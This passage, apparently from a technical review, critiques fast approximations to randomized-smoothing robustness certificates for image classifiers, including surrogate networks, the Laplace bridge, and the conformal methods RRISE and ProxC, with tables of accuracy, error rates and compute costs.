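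Bhardwaj and colleagues measured how often the surrogate overestimated and underestimated the sampled radius, counting only images for which both the surrogate and sampling gave a radius above 0.25. At σ = 0.5, the ResNet-20 surrogate overestimated the radius on 22.9% of the test set, by 37% on average, and underestimated it on 26.7%. Across all surrogates at σ = 0.25 and σ = 0.5, the radius was overestimated on about a fifth of the test set, by 27% to 37% on average. These errors are hard to see in the ACR because they mostly cancel. At σ = 0.5, the overestimates add 0.047 to the average radius and the underestimates subtract 0.057.

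The paper notes that a predicted radius can exceed the sampled one without being false, because sampling underestimates the true radius. This is correct but explains very little of the overestimation. At σ = 0.5, the images that ResNet-20 overestimated had an average sampled radius of 0.76. At that radius, 100,000 samples fall short of the true radius by about 0.01, while the average overestimate was 0.205. Most of these certificates therefore give a larger radius than the smoothing theorem can support, at a rate roughly 200 times the usual α of 0.001.

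The error comes from the surrogate, which has to predict how an image will be classified under noise without seeing any noise. Sampling noise in the training data doesn't explain it either, because a class's count typically varied by only about 66 votes in 100,000 when Bhardwaj and colleagues repeated the sampling for 50 images at σ = 1. They acknowledge that their method lacks a mathematical foundation for its estimates.

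Because the surrogate is an ordinary network, an attacker can also search for a small change to the image that raises the vote share the surrogate predicts. The check against 100 real votes compares only the winning class, so an image with p_A = 0.8 would nearly always pass it.

The surrogate's top class doesn't depend on the noise, so a user could take it as the guessed class and compute an ordinary Clopper-Pearson bound from its share of those 100 votes. That certificate would be valid for each input and would reach a radius of 1.5σ for a unanimous vote, with the same number of forward passes.

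### The cost of the training data

Recording the votes took 180 to 190 hours, and training the surrogate took 15 to 70 minutes. The surrogate saves about 11.4 seconds per certificate, so the time saved exceeds the setup time only after roughly 58,000 images, and the CIFAR-10 test set has 10,000. A new base classifier or noise level needs a new set of votes.

Bhardwaj and colleagues tested their surrogate only on CIFAR-10. Park and colleagues, who propose a rival surrogate, retrained it on harder data sets and added a correction computed on held-out inputs. It correctly certified 17.8% of CIFAR-100 images at any positive radius, compared with 34.8% for sampling with 10,000 samples. On Tiny ImageNet, the figures were 22.4% and 28.0%. In the comparison by Lin and colleagues, however, the surrogate certified more images than sampling did, 30.4% against 21.8% on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5 and radius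 1.0. A surrogate trained to imitate sampling shouldn't beat it by this much, so it more likely overestimated the radii than produced a better certificate.

### From one run to a Gaussian, and from there to a Dirichlet

Lin and colleagues need no surrogate and no noisy training. Their procedure works out how noise would move the network's logits.

1. Run the network once on the clean image. Record the features φ(x), which are the outputs of the second-to-last layer, and the logits Wφ(x), where W is the weight matrix of the last layer.
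2. Compute J, the matrix of derivatives of the features with respect to the pixels. For a noise vector ε, approximate the new features by φ(x) + Jε.
3. Treat the noisy logits as Gaussian with mean Wφ(x) and covariance σ²WJJᵀWᵀ, plus two terms for uncertainty about W.
4. Convert this Gaussian into a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over lists of class probabilities that add up to 1.
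5. Draw 100,000 lists and count how often the top class has the largest entry.
6. Compute L and the radius from this count, as in CERTIFY.

The third step would be exact if the features were a linear function of the pixels and W were fixed, because a linear function of Gaussian noise is Gaussian. The extra terms describe how uncertain the last layer's weights are given the training data. The smoothed classifier uses fixed weights, so these terms describe a slightly different classifier.

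The conversion in the fourth step is called the Laplace bridge. If μ_k is the mean of logit k, v_k its variance and K the number of classes, the Dirichlet parameters are

a_k = (1/v_k) · [1 − 2/K + (e^(μ_k)/K²) · (e^(−μ_1) + … + e^(−μ_K))].

The average probability of class k is then a_k divided by the sum of all the parameters, and the draws vary less when this sum is larger. The formula uses only the variance of each logit, not the covariances between logits.

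### How much time the formula saves

Lin and colleagues give the compute as O(K + N) for N draws, compared with O(nC + N) for sampling, where n is the number of noisy copies and C is the compute for one network run. Their formula leaves out the derivatives, which normally take at least one backward pass per class, each using about as much compute as two forward passes. It also counts each draw as a single operation, although a draw contains K numbers, one for each class. On ImageNet, 100,000 draws contain 100 million numbers.

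The measured times reflect these omissions. On an A100, the method took 0.7 seconds per CIFAR-10 image and 10.8 seconds per ImageNet image, respectively 14 and 11 times faster than sampling. The same card could run the ImageNet network on about 8,700 noisy copies in 10.8 seconds. CERTIFY keeps its guarantee with that many samples and, by the formula of Seferis and colleagues, loses only about 4% of a typical radius.

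The speed-ups are larger on small devices, which can't process many noisy copies in parallel. The times are for one CIFAR-10 image.

| Device | Network | Sampling | Laplace bridge | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jetson Orin Nano | ResNet-110 | 91.8 s | 2.8 s | 33 |
| Jetson Orin Nano | SqueezeNet | 33.3 s | 1.2 s | 28 |
| Raspberry Pi 4 | SqueezeNet | 690.9 s | 1.4 s | 494 |
| Raspberry Pi 4 | ShuffleNet | 240.2 s | 0.9 s | 267 |

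The Jetson, unlike the Raspberry Pi, has a graphics processor. Even the 494-fold case leaves time for real sampling, because in 1.4 seconds the Raspberry Pi could run SqueezeNet on about 200 noisy copies, enough to certify a radius of 1.8σ if it gives them all the same label.

### What the theorem assumes

The 100,000 draws come from the Dirichlet distribution, so the 99.9% confidence applies to the Dirichlet's top-class probability. That probability estimates the network's p_A using two approximations, the linear features and the Laplace bridge.

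Lin and colleagues give no bound for the linear step. Their derivation requires the noise vector to be short, but at σ = 0.5 its length is about 28 on CIFAR-10 and 194 on ImageNet, compared with about 1 for the changes the certificates concern.

For the bridge, they state a theorem. It bounds the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another, between the Gaussian model's class probabilities and the Dirichlet. The bound is proportional to the size of the logits' covariance, under three assumptions:

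- the covariance is small
- the first and second derivatives of softmax, the function that turns logits into probabilities, are bounded
- both probability densities have bounded curvature near their mean.

The second assumption always holds. The paper doesn't measure the first on its networks or give a numerical value for the constant in the bound, so a user can't convert the theorem into a deduction from L.

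The size of the covariance matters a great deal. Suppose two classes have logits m and −m, and noise raises one by exactly as much as it lowers the other, with standard deviation s. Under the Gaussian model, the top class wins with probability Φ(m/s). Setting m to 0.842s keeps this probability at 0.80 for every s, so the radius should always be 0.84σ. The bridge gives the following:

| Standard deviation s | Top-class probability under the Dirichlet | Radius with unlimited draws |
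|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.801 | 0.85σ |
| 0.5 | 0.833 | 0.97σ |
| 1 | 0.903 | 1.30σ |
| 2 | 0.985 | 2.17σ |

The approximation is good when noise barely changes the logits. When noise shifts them by a unit or more, the Dirichlet is heavily skewed towards the top class and the radius is far too large, which more draws would not correct.

With three or more classes, small covariance doesn't guarantee that the bridge is accurate. Suppose that the top logit leads its only close competitor by 1 on average and that both have a standard deviation of 1. If their correlation is 0.9, the lead varies little and p_A is 0.99, but if it is −0.9, p_A is 0.70. The bridge uses only the variances, so it returns the same certificate for both cases, although the true radii are 2.24σ and 0.51σ. Dividing the lead and the standard deviations by 100 makes the covariances 10,000 times smaller but changes neither value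 of p_A, and the bridge still returns the same certificate for both.

The proof does not account for this because it uses a different Dirichlet from the algorithm. The proof's Dirichlet must match both the mean and the covariance of the Gaussian model, but fixing the mean leaves only one free parameter to match the whole covariance, so with more than two classes such a Dirichlet generally does not exist. The third assumption is also hard to reconcile with the first, since a density becomes more sharply curved around a point as it concentrates there. The theorem therefore does not establish that the bridge used by the algorithm is accurate, let alone the certificate.

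### The same networks under real noise

Lin and colleagues compare certified accuracy at σ = 0.5, using 100,000 noise samples for the standard procedure and 100,000 Dirichlet draws for their own.

| Data | Method | Noisy training | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Sampling | no | 8.4% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Sampling | yes | 63.4% | 41.4% | 21.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Laplace bridge | no | 85.4% | 81.1% | 75.2% |
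| ImageNet | Sampling | no | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| ImageNet | Sampling | yes | 56.5% | 45.4% | 34.6% |
| ImageNet | Laplace bridge | no | 67.0% | 58.2% | 46.5% |

They present these results as stronger certified robustness, but for the networks trained without noise, nearly all of the Laplace-bridge certificates at a radius of 1.0 are probably wrong about the smoothed classifier. Both methods estimate the same p_A, and sampling estimates it almost exactly. A radius of 1.0 requires a p_A of at least 0.977. With 100,000 samples, the standard procedure will usually certify any image whose p_A is above 0.979, and it certified none at this radius. The Laplace-bridge certificates could be right only if three quarters of the CIFAR-10 images had a p_A between these two values.

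This reading assumes that both rows use the same network, as the paper's labels suggest. Lin and colleagues don't compare the two methods image by image, which would show whether the reading is right. Anyone with the network could make that comparison by drawing 1,000 noise samples for each certified image and checking whether the network assigns about 98% of them to the certified class.

The radius σΦ⁻¹(p_A) wouldn't apply even if the certificate were about the formula's own prediction instead of the smoothed classifier's, because, unlike p_A, a probability computed from the derivatives at a single point can change abruptly between neighbouring images.

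Noisy training raises p_A, and with it the sampled accuracy, but Lin and colleagues found that it modestly lowered the certified accuracy computed with the Laplace bridge. They attribute the drop to less separation between classes and more variance in the logits. The Laplace bridge is a poor basis for a certificate if its estimate of p_A falls when p_A rises.

### How good the linear step is by itself

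Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness*, tested a linear approximation without the Dirichlet step. For two classes, let g be the top class's margin on the clean image and ‖∇g‖ the length of its gradient. Their estimate is

p_A ≈ Φ(g / (σ‖∇g‖)).

For more than two classes, the estimate uses a multivariate normal distribution that includes the correlations the bridge leaves out. Putting the two-class estimate into the radius formula cancels σ and gives g/‖∇g‖, the distance at which the margin would reach zero if the network were linear. A network that is nearly flat at the image but changes sharply nearby would therefore get a large radius, even if an adversarial example were very close.

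Han and colleagues compared the estimate with one computed from 10,000 noise samples per image. On a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, it was accurate for small σ and got worse as σ grew. Networks trained to have small gradients stayed accurate over a wider range because they are closer to linear. Averaging the margin and its gradient over a few noisy copies also reduced the error, and about five copies were enough. For 50 images at σ = 0.1, the plain estimate took 2 seconds, the averaged one took 6 seconds, and sampling took 20 minutes.

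They prove an error bound only for classifiers with quadratic boundaries. They use the estimates to find fragile images and classes, and a formula is a sensible replacement for sampling in that task because an occasional error does little harm. The formula could also supply the prior for a betting test.

A formula could support a certificate if someone proved that p̃ exceeds p_A by at most some δ, because σΦ⁻¹(L − δ) would then be a valid radius. *Exact Gaussian Moment Matching for Residual Networks* (2026) notes that computing a network's exact output distribution under Gaussian noise is NP-hard. *Exact Upper and Lower Bounds for the Output Distribution of Neural Networks* (2025) proves bounds on the distribution instead, but only for inputs in a bounded box, and leaves larger networks to future work. The bounds would also have to be very tight, because with L = 0.999, a δ of 0.01 shortens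 the radius from 3.09σ to 2.29σ. Park and colleagues estimate a similar deduction from held-out inputs, which controls the error on average but not for each input.

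## Calibrated shortcuts whose guarantee holds on average (2026)

A surrogate network that sometimes overestimates p_A can still support a guarantee if the user knows how large its overestimates tend to be. Conformal calibration measures the overestimates on held-out inputs and subtracts an allowance from every later prediction. Two methods from 2026 use such calibration to certify inputs with far fewer forward passes than CERTIFY, but their error-rate guarantees hold only on average over inputs.

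### An offset from nine errors

Let γ be the share of later predictions that may still be too high. The basic procedure is:

1. Take M inputs that played no part in training the surrogate.
2. For each one, subtract the measured top-class probability from the predicted one.
3. Sort the M errors. Multiply M + 1 by 1 − γ, round up, and take the error at that position as the offset δ.
4. Subtract δ from every later prediction.

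Suppose nine held-out inputs give the errors −0.05, −0.03, −0.01, 0.00, 0.01, 0.02, 0.04, 0.07 and 0.15, and γ is 20%. Since (9 + 1) × (1 − 0.2) = 8, δ is the eighth smallest error, 0.07. Subtracting δ lowers a later prediction of 0.95 to 0.88.

This works because the next input's error, when added to the list, is equally likely to take any of the ten ranks, provided that every ordering of the ten errors is equally likely. It exceeds 0.07 only if it ranks ninth or tenth, which has a probability of 2 in 10. The argument holds however bad the surrogate is, because a bad surrogate gets a larger offset.

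The assumption about order is called exchangeability, and independent draws from one distribution satisfy it. Training images violate it because the surrogate fits them better than new images. Inputs that an adversary picks also violate it.

A small γ needs a large calibration set. With nine errors and γ = 5%, the rule requires the tenth smallest error, which doesn't exist. The set must have at least 1/γ − 1 inputs, which is 19 for γ = 5% and 999 for γ = 0.1%.

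### One pass through a corrected surrogate

In RRISE, Park and colleagues train a surrogate on recorded vote shares, as Bhardwaj and colleagues did, and then calibrate it. They use 10,000 noise samples per training image. The surrogate starts as a copy of the base classifier, and they retrain only its last layer.

For calibration, they compute a Clopper-Pearson lower bound, with failure probability β, on how often the base classifier returns the surrogate's class under noise. The error is the surrogate's top probability q_A minus this bound. For a new image, one forward pass gives the class and the radius

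σΦ⁻¹(q_A − δ).

This radius can be too large only if the new error exceeds δ, which has probability at most γ, or if a Clopper-Pearson bound for the new image would have failed, which has probability at most β. That bound is used only in the proof and doesn't have to be computed. The total failure probability is therefore at most β + γ. If q_A − δ is above one half and neither failure occurs, the surrogate's class is also the smoothed classifier's answer, because two classes can't both have more than half the votes.

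The training loss is cross-entropy, which is linear in the recorded shares, so their sampling noise cancels out on average. The Jensen-Shannon loss of Bhardwaj and colleagues has a bias that shrinks in proportion to 1/n. With 10,000 samples per image this bias should be tiny, and the starting weights seem to matter more. Starting the Jensen-Shannon surrogate from the base classifier instead of random weights raised its reported accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 17.8% to 40.0%. RRISE reached only 33.9% but had a smaller offset, 0.16 against 0.42.

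### How close RRISE comes to sampling

The table gives the reported share of images that each method classifies correctly and certifies at any positive radius.

| Data | σ | RRISE, 1 pass | 10,000 samples | 500 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST (pictures of clothing) | 0.25 | 87.44% | 87.63% | 87.65% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 70.26% | 70.88% | 70.98% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.10 | 33.91% | 34.75% | 34.83% |
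| Tiny ImageNet | 0.10 | 27.43% | 27.98% | 27.96% |

RRISE's accuracy at radius zero is within 0.84 percentage points of sampling's on every data set. However, the comparison uses a failure probability of 0.25 for all methods, 250 times the usual 0.001. Also, 500 samples do as well as 10,000 at radius zero, so RRISE's single pass replaces closer to 500 passes than 10,000.

The accuracies also don't seem to include the calibration. Park and colleagues repeated the calibration at stricter failure levels and report exactly the same accuracy at every level, although the offset grows so much that some certificates become impossible. Since q_A can't exceed 1, no radius can exceed σΦ⁻¹(1 − δ). The next table gives the offset at each failure level, with this largest possible radius in brackets.

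| Data | 25% | 10% | 5% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | 0.00 (no limit) | 0.00 (no limit) | 0.07 (1.48σ) | 0.28 (0.58σ) |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.02 (2.05σ) | 0.14 (1.08σ) | 0.22 (0.77σ) | 0.40 (0.25σ) |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.16 (0.99σ) | 0.44 (0.15σ) | 0.57 (none) | 0.76 (none) |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.10 (1.28σ) | 0.33 (0.44σ) | 0.45 (0.13σ) | 0.66 (none) |

At a failure level of 1%, RRISE can't certify any CIFAR-100 images, yet the paper lists 33.91%. Even at 25%, an image needs a q_A above 0.66 to get a certificate, so the true figure is almost certainly lower than reported. The comparison is more reliable on FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, where the offsets at 25% are close to zero. The same problem affects the low accuracies that Park and colleagues report for the randomly initialised Jensen-Shannon surrogate on the two harder data sets, because its offsets there are 0.98 and 0.65.

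For comparison, 10,000 unanimous noise samples certify a radius of 3.31σ with a 1% failure probability that applies to each input separately. RRISE can't reach CERTIFY's usual 0.1% with the roughly 1,000 calibration images used here, because β uses up part of that 0.1% and the remainder is too small for a calibration set of that size.

Park and colleagues report that RRISE and sampling give the same average radius among images with a calibrated probability between 0.5 and 0.75, as evidence that calibration doesn't inflate radii. This agreement is almost no evidence, because any method that spreads its probabilities evenly over this range gets an average radius of 0.32σ. That is 0.08 at σ = 0.25 and 0.03 at σ = 0.10, the same values reported for both methods.

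### A proxy for one radius

Zargarbashi and colleagues address the fixed-radius task with ProxC, which replaces the full certificate with a proxy, a rule that takes little compute and approves or rejects an image at a preset radius r. The proxy runs the network on one noisy copy of the image and approves if the score for the predicted class is above a threshold λ. The predicted class still comes from a vote among 50 noisy copies.

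A false approval occurs when an attack of length at most r changes the predicted class and the proxy still approves the attacked image. The procedure keeps the average rate of false approvals below α by setting λ as follows.

1. Take n unlabelled images, between 200 and 500 in most experiments, and run the full certificate on each with 2,000 samples.
2. Set aside those that pass. No attack within r can change their class, so they can't produce a false approval.
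3. Add noise once to each of the others and record the proxy's score.
4. Choose the lowest λ for which (1 + number of these images approved) / (n + 1) is at most α_r.

The stricter level α_r allows for the attack. Moving an image by r can raise the proxy's approval probability from p to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + r/σ), by the same worst case that gives the certified radius. Calibration on clean images therefore has to aim for

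α_r = Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) − r/σ).

The bound on the raised probability is concave in p, so its average over images is at most its value at the average p. A clean rate of α_r therefore keeps the attacked rate at or below α. For α = 5%, σ = 0.5 and r = 0.25, α_r is 1.6%. With 500 calibration images, λ must be high enough that the proxy approves at most seven of the images that failed the full certificate.

Only the clean version of an attacked image has to be exchangeable with the calibration set. *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (2025) uses a similar argument to guarantee sets of possible labels under attack.

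The proof has one gap, which is that it treats the predicted class as fixed by the image, although a vote among 50 noisy copies is random. If a clean image only just passes the full certificate, an attack can bring its vote close to a tie. The 50 copies may then give the wrong class almost half the time, and the stated α doesn't include this error.

### What the proxy saves

An image that the proxy rejects may still be robust. The user can use the proxy alone and leave such images uncertified, or run the full certificate on rejected images as a fallback. The table gives results for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with σ = 0.5 and α = 5%. The full certificate takes 2,000 passes in total, and the proxy alone takes 51.

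| r | Full certificate approves | Proxy approves | Approved by proxy but not by full certificate | Passes with fallback | Reduction with fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.8% | 72.9% | 4.17% | 523 | 3.8 times |
| 0.14 | 70.1% | 56.1% | 2.29% | 829 | 2.4 times |
| 0.25 | 64.9% | 46.3% | 1.25% | 1,042 | 1.9 times |
| 0.50 | 54.7% | 29.0% | 0.26% | 1,512 | 1.3 times |

The proxy alone is useful at small radii, but by r = 0.5 it approves only about half as many images as the full certificate. At r = 0.75 it approves none, because α_r is 0.08% and this requires about 1,200 calibration images, more than the experiments used. A larger calibration set would allow approvals at this radius, though probably few.

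The fallback recovers the robust images that the proxy rejected, but it doesn't remove false approvals because it never checks images that the proxy approved. At r = 0.14, the combined method approves 72.35% of images and the full certificate approves 70.06%. The difference is the 2.29% of images that the proxy approved but the full certificate did not.

A more compute-intensive calibration makes the proxy less conservative. It estimates each calibration image's approval probability from up to 20,000 noise samples, then applies the worst-case formula to each image instead of to the average. With a vision transformer, this raised the share of images approved at r = 0.5 from 37.5% to 49.8%, compared with 68.4% for the full certificate. It also made approval possible at r = 0.75, where the share was 38.9%.

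At the other extreme, a variant called ProxC-A needs only one noisy pass per query, which it uses for both the class and the approval. Its guarantee applies to that one random prediction, not to the smoothed classifier's answer.

The fallback always draws its full sample, and Zargarbashi and colleagues leave early stopping to future work. A sequential test would reduce the number of samples the fallback needs and might make the proxy unnecessary. At r = 0.14, a betting test with α = 0.001 certifies an input after 19 samples if they all agree. The proxy mostly saves work on such easy images, where the betting test gives a pointwise guarantee with fewer samples than the 50 that ProxC uses for the label.

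### Where the errors gather

Over 100,000 queries at α = 0.001, the pointwise guarantee of Cohen and colleagues allows at most 100 false certificates on average, whatever the inputs. ProxC at 5% may produce 5,000 false approvals, and RRISE at 25%, the level used in its main comparison, may produce 25,000 overstated probabilities.

Zargarbashi and colleagues measured how unevenly the errors are distributed. On CIFAR-10 at r = 0.12, where α_r is 2.97%, they averaged over 500 random calibration sets of 500 images each.

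| Class | Unsupported approvals, share of all images | Images approved | Unsupported approvals, share of approved images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck | 3.46% | 62.1% | 5.6% |
| Deer | 3.16% | 25.4% | 12.4% |
| Cat | 2.75% | 23.0% | 12.0% |
| Dog | 2.08% | 35.0% | 6.0% |
| Ship | 2.51% | 66.0% | 3.8% |
| All ten classes | 2.80% | 47.0% | 5.95% |

Four of the ten classes exceed α_r, but none by much. The last column matters more to someone who acts on approvals, because the guarantee limits false approvals as a share of all inputs, including those the proxy rejects. The share among approved inputs can be much higher. The full certificate would have rejected about one in eight approved deer images. Errors are also concentrated just above the threshold. Images with a proxy score between 0.66 and 0.88 had an error rate of 10% to 11%, compared with 0.1% for the top tenth.

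The proof for RRISE also bounds the error only on average over all inputs, although Park and colleagues state that an input with a positive radius has a correct certificate with probability at least 1 − β − γ. If β + γ is 25% and half of all inputs get a positive radius, up to half of those certificates could be false.

On ImageNet at r = 0.12, the error rate was 4.28% in the worst 100 classes and zero in the best 100. Part of this gap could be chance if the classes were ranked by the same errors used to calculate these rates.

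Calibrating each class separately would bound the error in each class, but every class would then need its own calibration set. At r = 0.25, each set would need at least 62 images. ImageNet would therefore need at least 62,000 images, and certifying them all would take at least 124 million forward passes. A proof would also have to cover attacks that change the predicted class and so move an image to a class with a looser threshold.

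The error rate also depends on which images are in the calibration set. At r = 0.25, sets of 500 images gave an average error rate of 1.58%, with a standard deviation of 0.61 percentage points between sets. With 5,000 images, the standard deviation fell to 0.26 points. A user who calibrates once can't tell from the calibration data whether their error rate is above or below the average.

### Inputs that drift and inputs that an attacker picks

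Suppose that 90% of the calibration images are clear, with an error rate of 1%, and 10% are foggy, with a rate of 41%. The average error rate is 5%. If half of the images are later foggy, it rises to 21%, although neither the network nor the threshold has changed. CERTIFY's error rate would remain at or below 0.1%.

Both research groups acknowledge this limit. Park and colleagues suggest monitoring the inputs or recalibrating when they change. Zargarbashi and colleagues propose running the full certificate on a few recent images and resetting λ, which needs no labels. Recalibrating is reasonable when the inputs drift slowly, but someone has to notice the change first, and images certified between the change and the recalibration have no valid guarantee.

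The two methods differ sharply when an attacker perturbs an ordinary image. ProxC's guarantee covers every perturbation up to r. Zargarbashi and colleagues also tested it on CIFAR-10 with PGD-RS, an attack designed for smoothed classifiers. At r = 0.25, the false-approval rate was 0.26%, far below the permitted 5%, and the proxy approved 27.8% of the attacked images. The attacker may know the network's weights but not the fresh noise drawn for each query.

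RRISE has no such protection. Its guarantee is that the smoothed classifier gives the same answer everywhere within the radius of a clean image, but a deployed system runs the surrogate on the attacked image. An attack could make the surrogate return another class with a q_A near 1, and an offset measured on clean images doesn't bound that error. Park and colleagues report no test on attacked inputs. A user could still certify clean images in advance with RRISE and later classify incoming images with the smoothed classifier, which takes about 100 samples per image.

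Neither guarantee holds if the attacker also chooses the clean image. The attacker can search offline for images that the proxy nearly always approves but that the classifier would get wrong after a small change, and then submit only those. The false-approval rate on these images could approach 100%. Zargarbashi and colleagues assume that this does not happen, which is hard to defend for a service open to hostile users. They recommend their method for uses that tolerate some error, such as auditing large data sets or deciding which inputs need the full certificate.

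### When the one-off cost is repaid

The break-even number of queries is the number of one-off passes divided by the passes saved per query. For RRISE on CIFAR-10, recording the votes takes 50,000 × 10,000 = 500 million passes. Park and colleagues add about 43,000 for training, which is consistent with counting three passes per batch of 512 images. Counting three per image gives up to 22 million. They leave out calibration, which takes another 10 million passes for 1,000 images with 10,000 samples each. The total is then about 532 million.

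| Method | One-off passes | Compared with | Saved per query | Queries to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RRISE, CIFAR-10 | 532 million | 10,000 samples | 9,999 | 53,000 |
| RRISE, CIFAR-10 | 532 million | 500 samples | 499 | 1,070,000 |
| ProxC alone, ImageNet | 1 million | 2,000 samples | 1,949 | 510 |
| ProxC with fallback, r = 0.14 | 1 million | 2,000 samples | 1,171 | 850 |
| ProxC with fallback, r = 0.5 | 1 million | 2,000 samples | 488 | 2,050 |

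The published break-even for RRISE in the first row is 50,010 queries, so the omissions make little difference. The break-even is about 60,000 queries on FashionMNIST and 100,000 on Tiny ImageNet, which has twice as many training images as CIFAR-10.

Park and colleagues also compare RRISE with two methods that stop sampling early, and report that RRISE breaks even with them on CIFAR-10 after about 211,000 and 181,000 queries. These figures match the looser settings of the two methods, which averaged 2,373 and 2,758 samples. With the stricter settings the paper also lists, which averaged 5,883 and 7,281 samples, RRISE breaks even after about 85,000 and 69,000 queries.

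Recording fewer votes would considerably reduce the one-off computation. With 500 noise samples per training image instead of 10,000, RRISE's reported accuracy changed by at most 0.12 percentage points on any of the four data sets. On CIFAR-10, the total would fall to about 57 million passes. RRISE would then break even after 5,700 queries compared with certification that uses 10,000 samples per query, or after 114,000 queries compared with certification that uses 500.

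ProxC makes up for its setup computation after fewer certifications than RRISE, because it requires no training and certifies only a few hundred images in advance. For a new base classifier, ProxC needs another million passes, whereas RRISE has to record the votes for the whole training set again.
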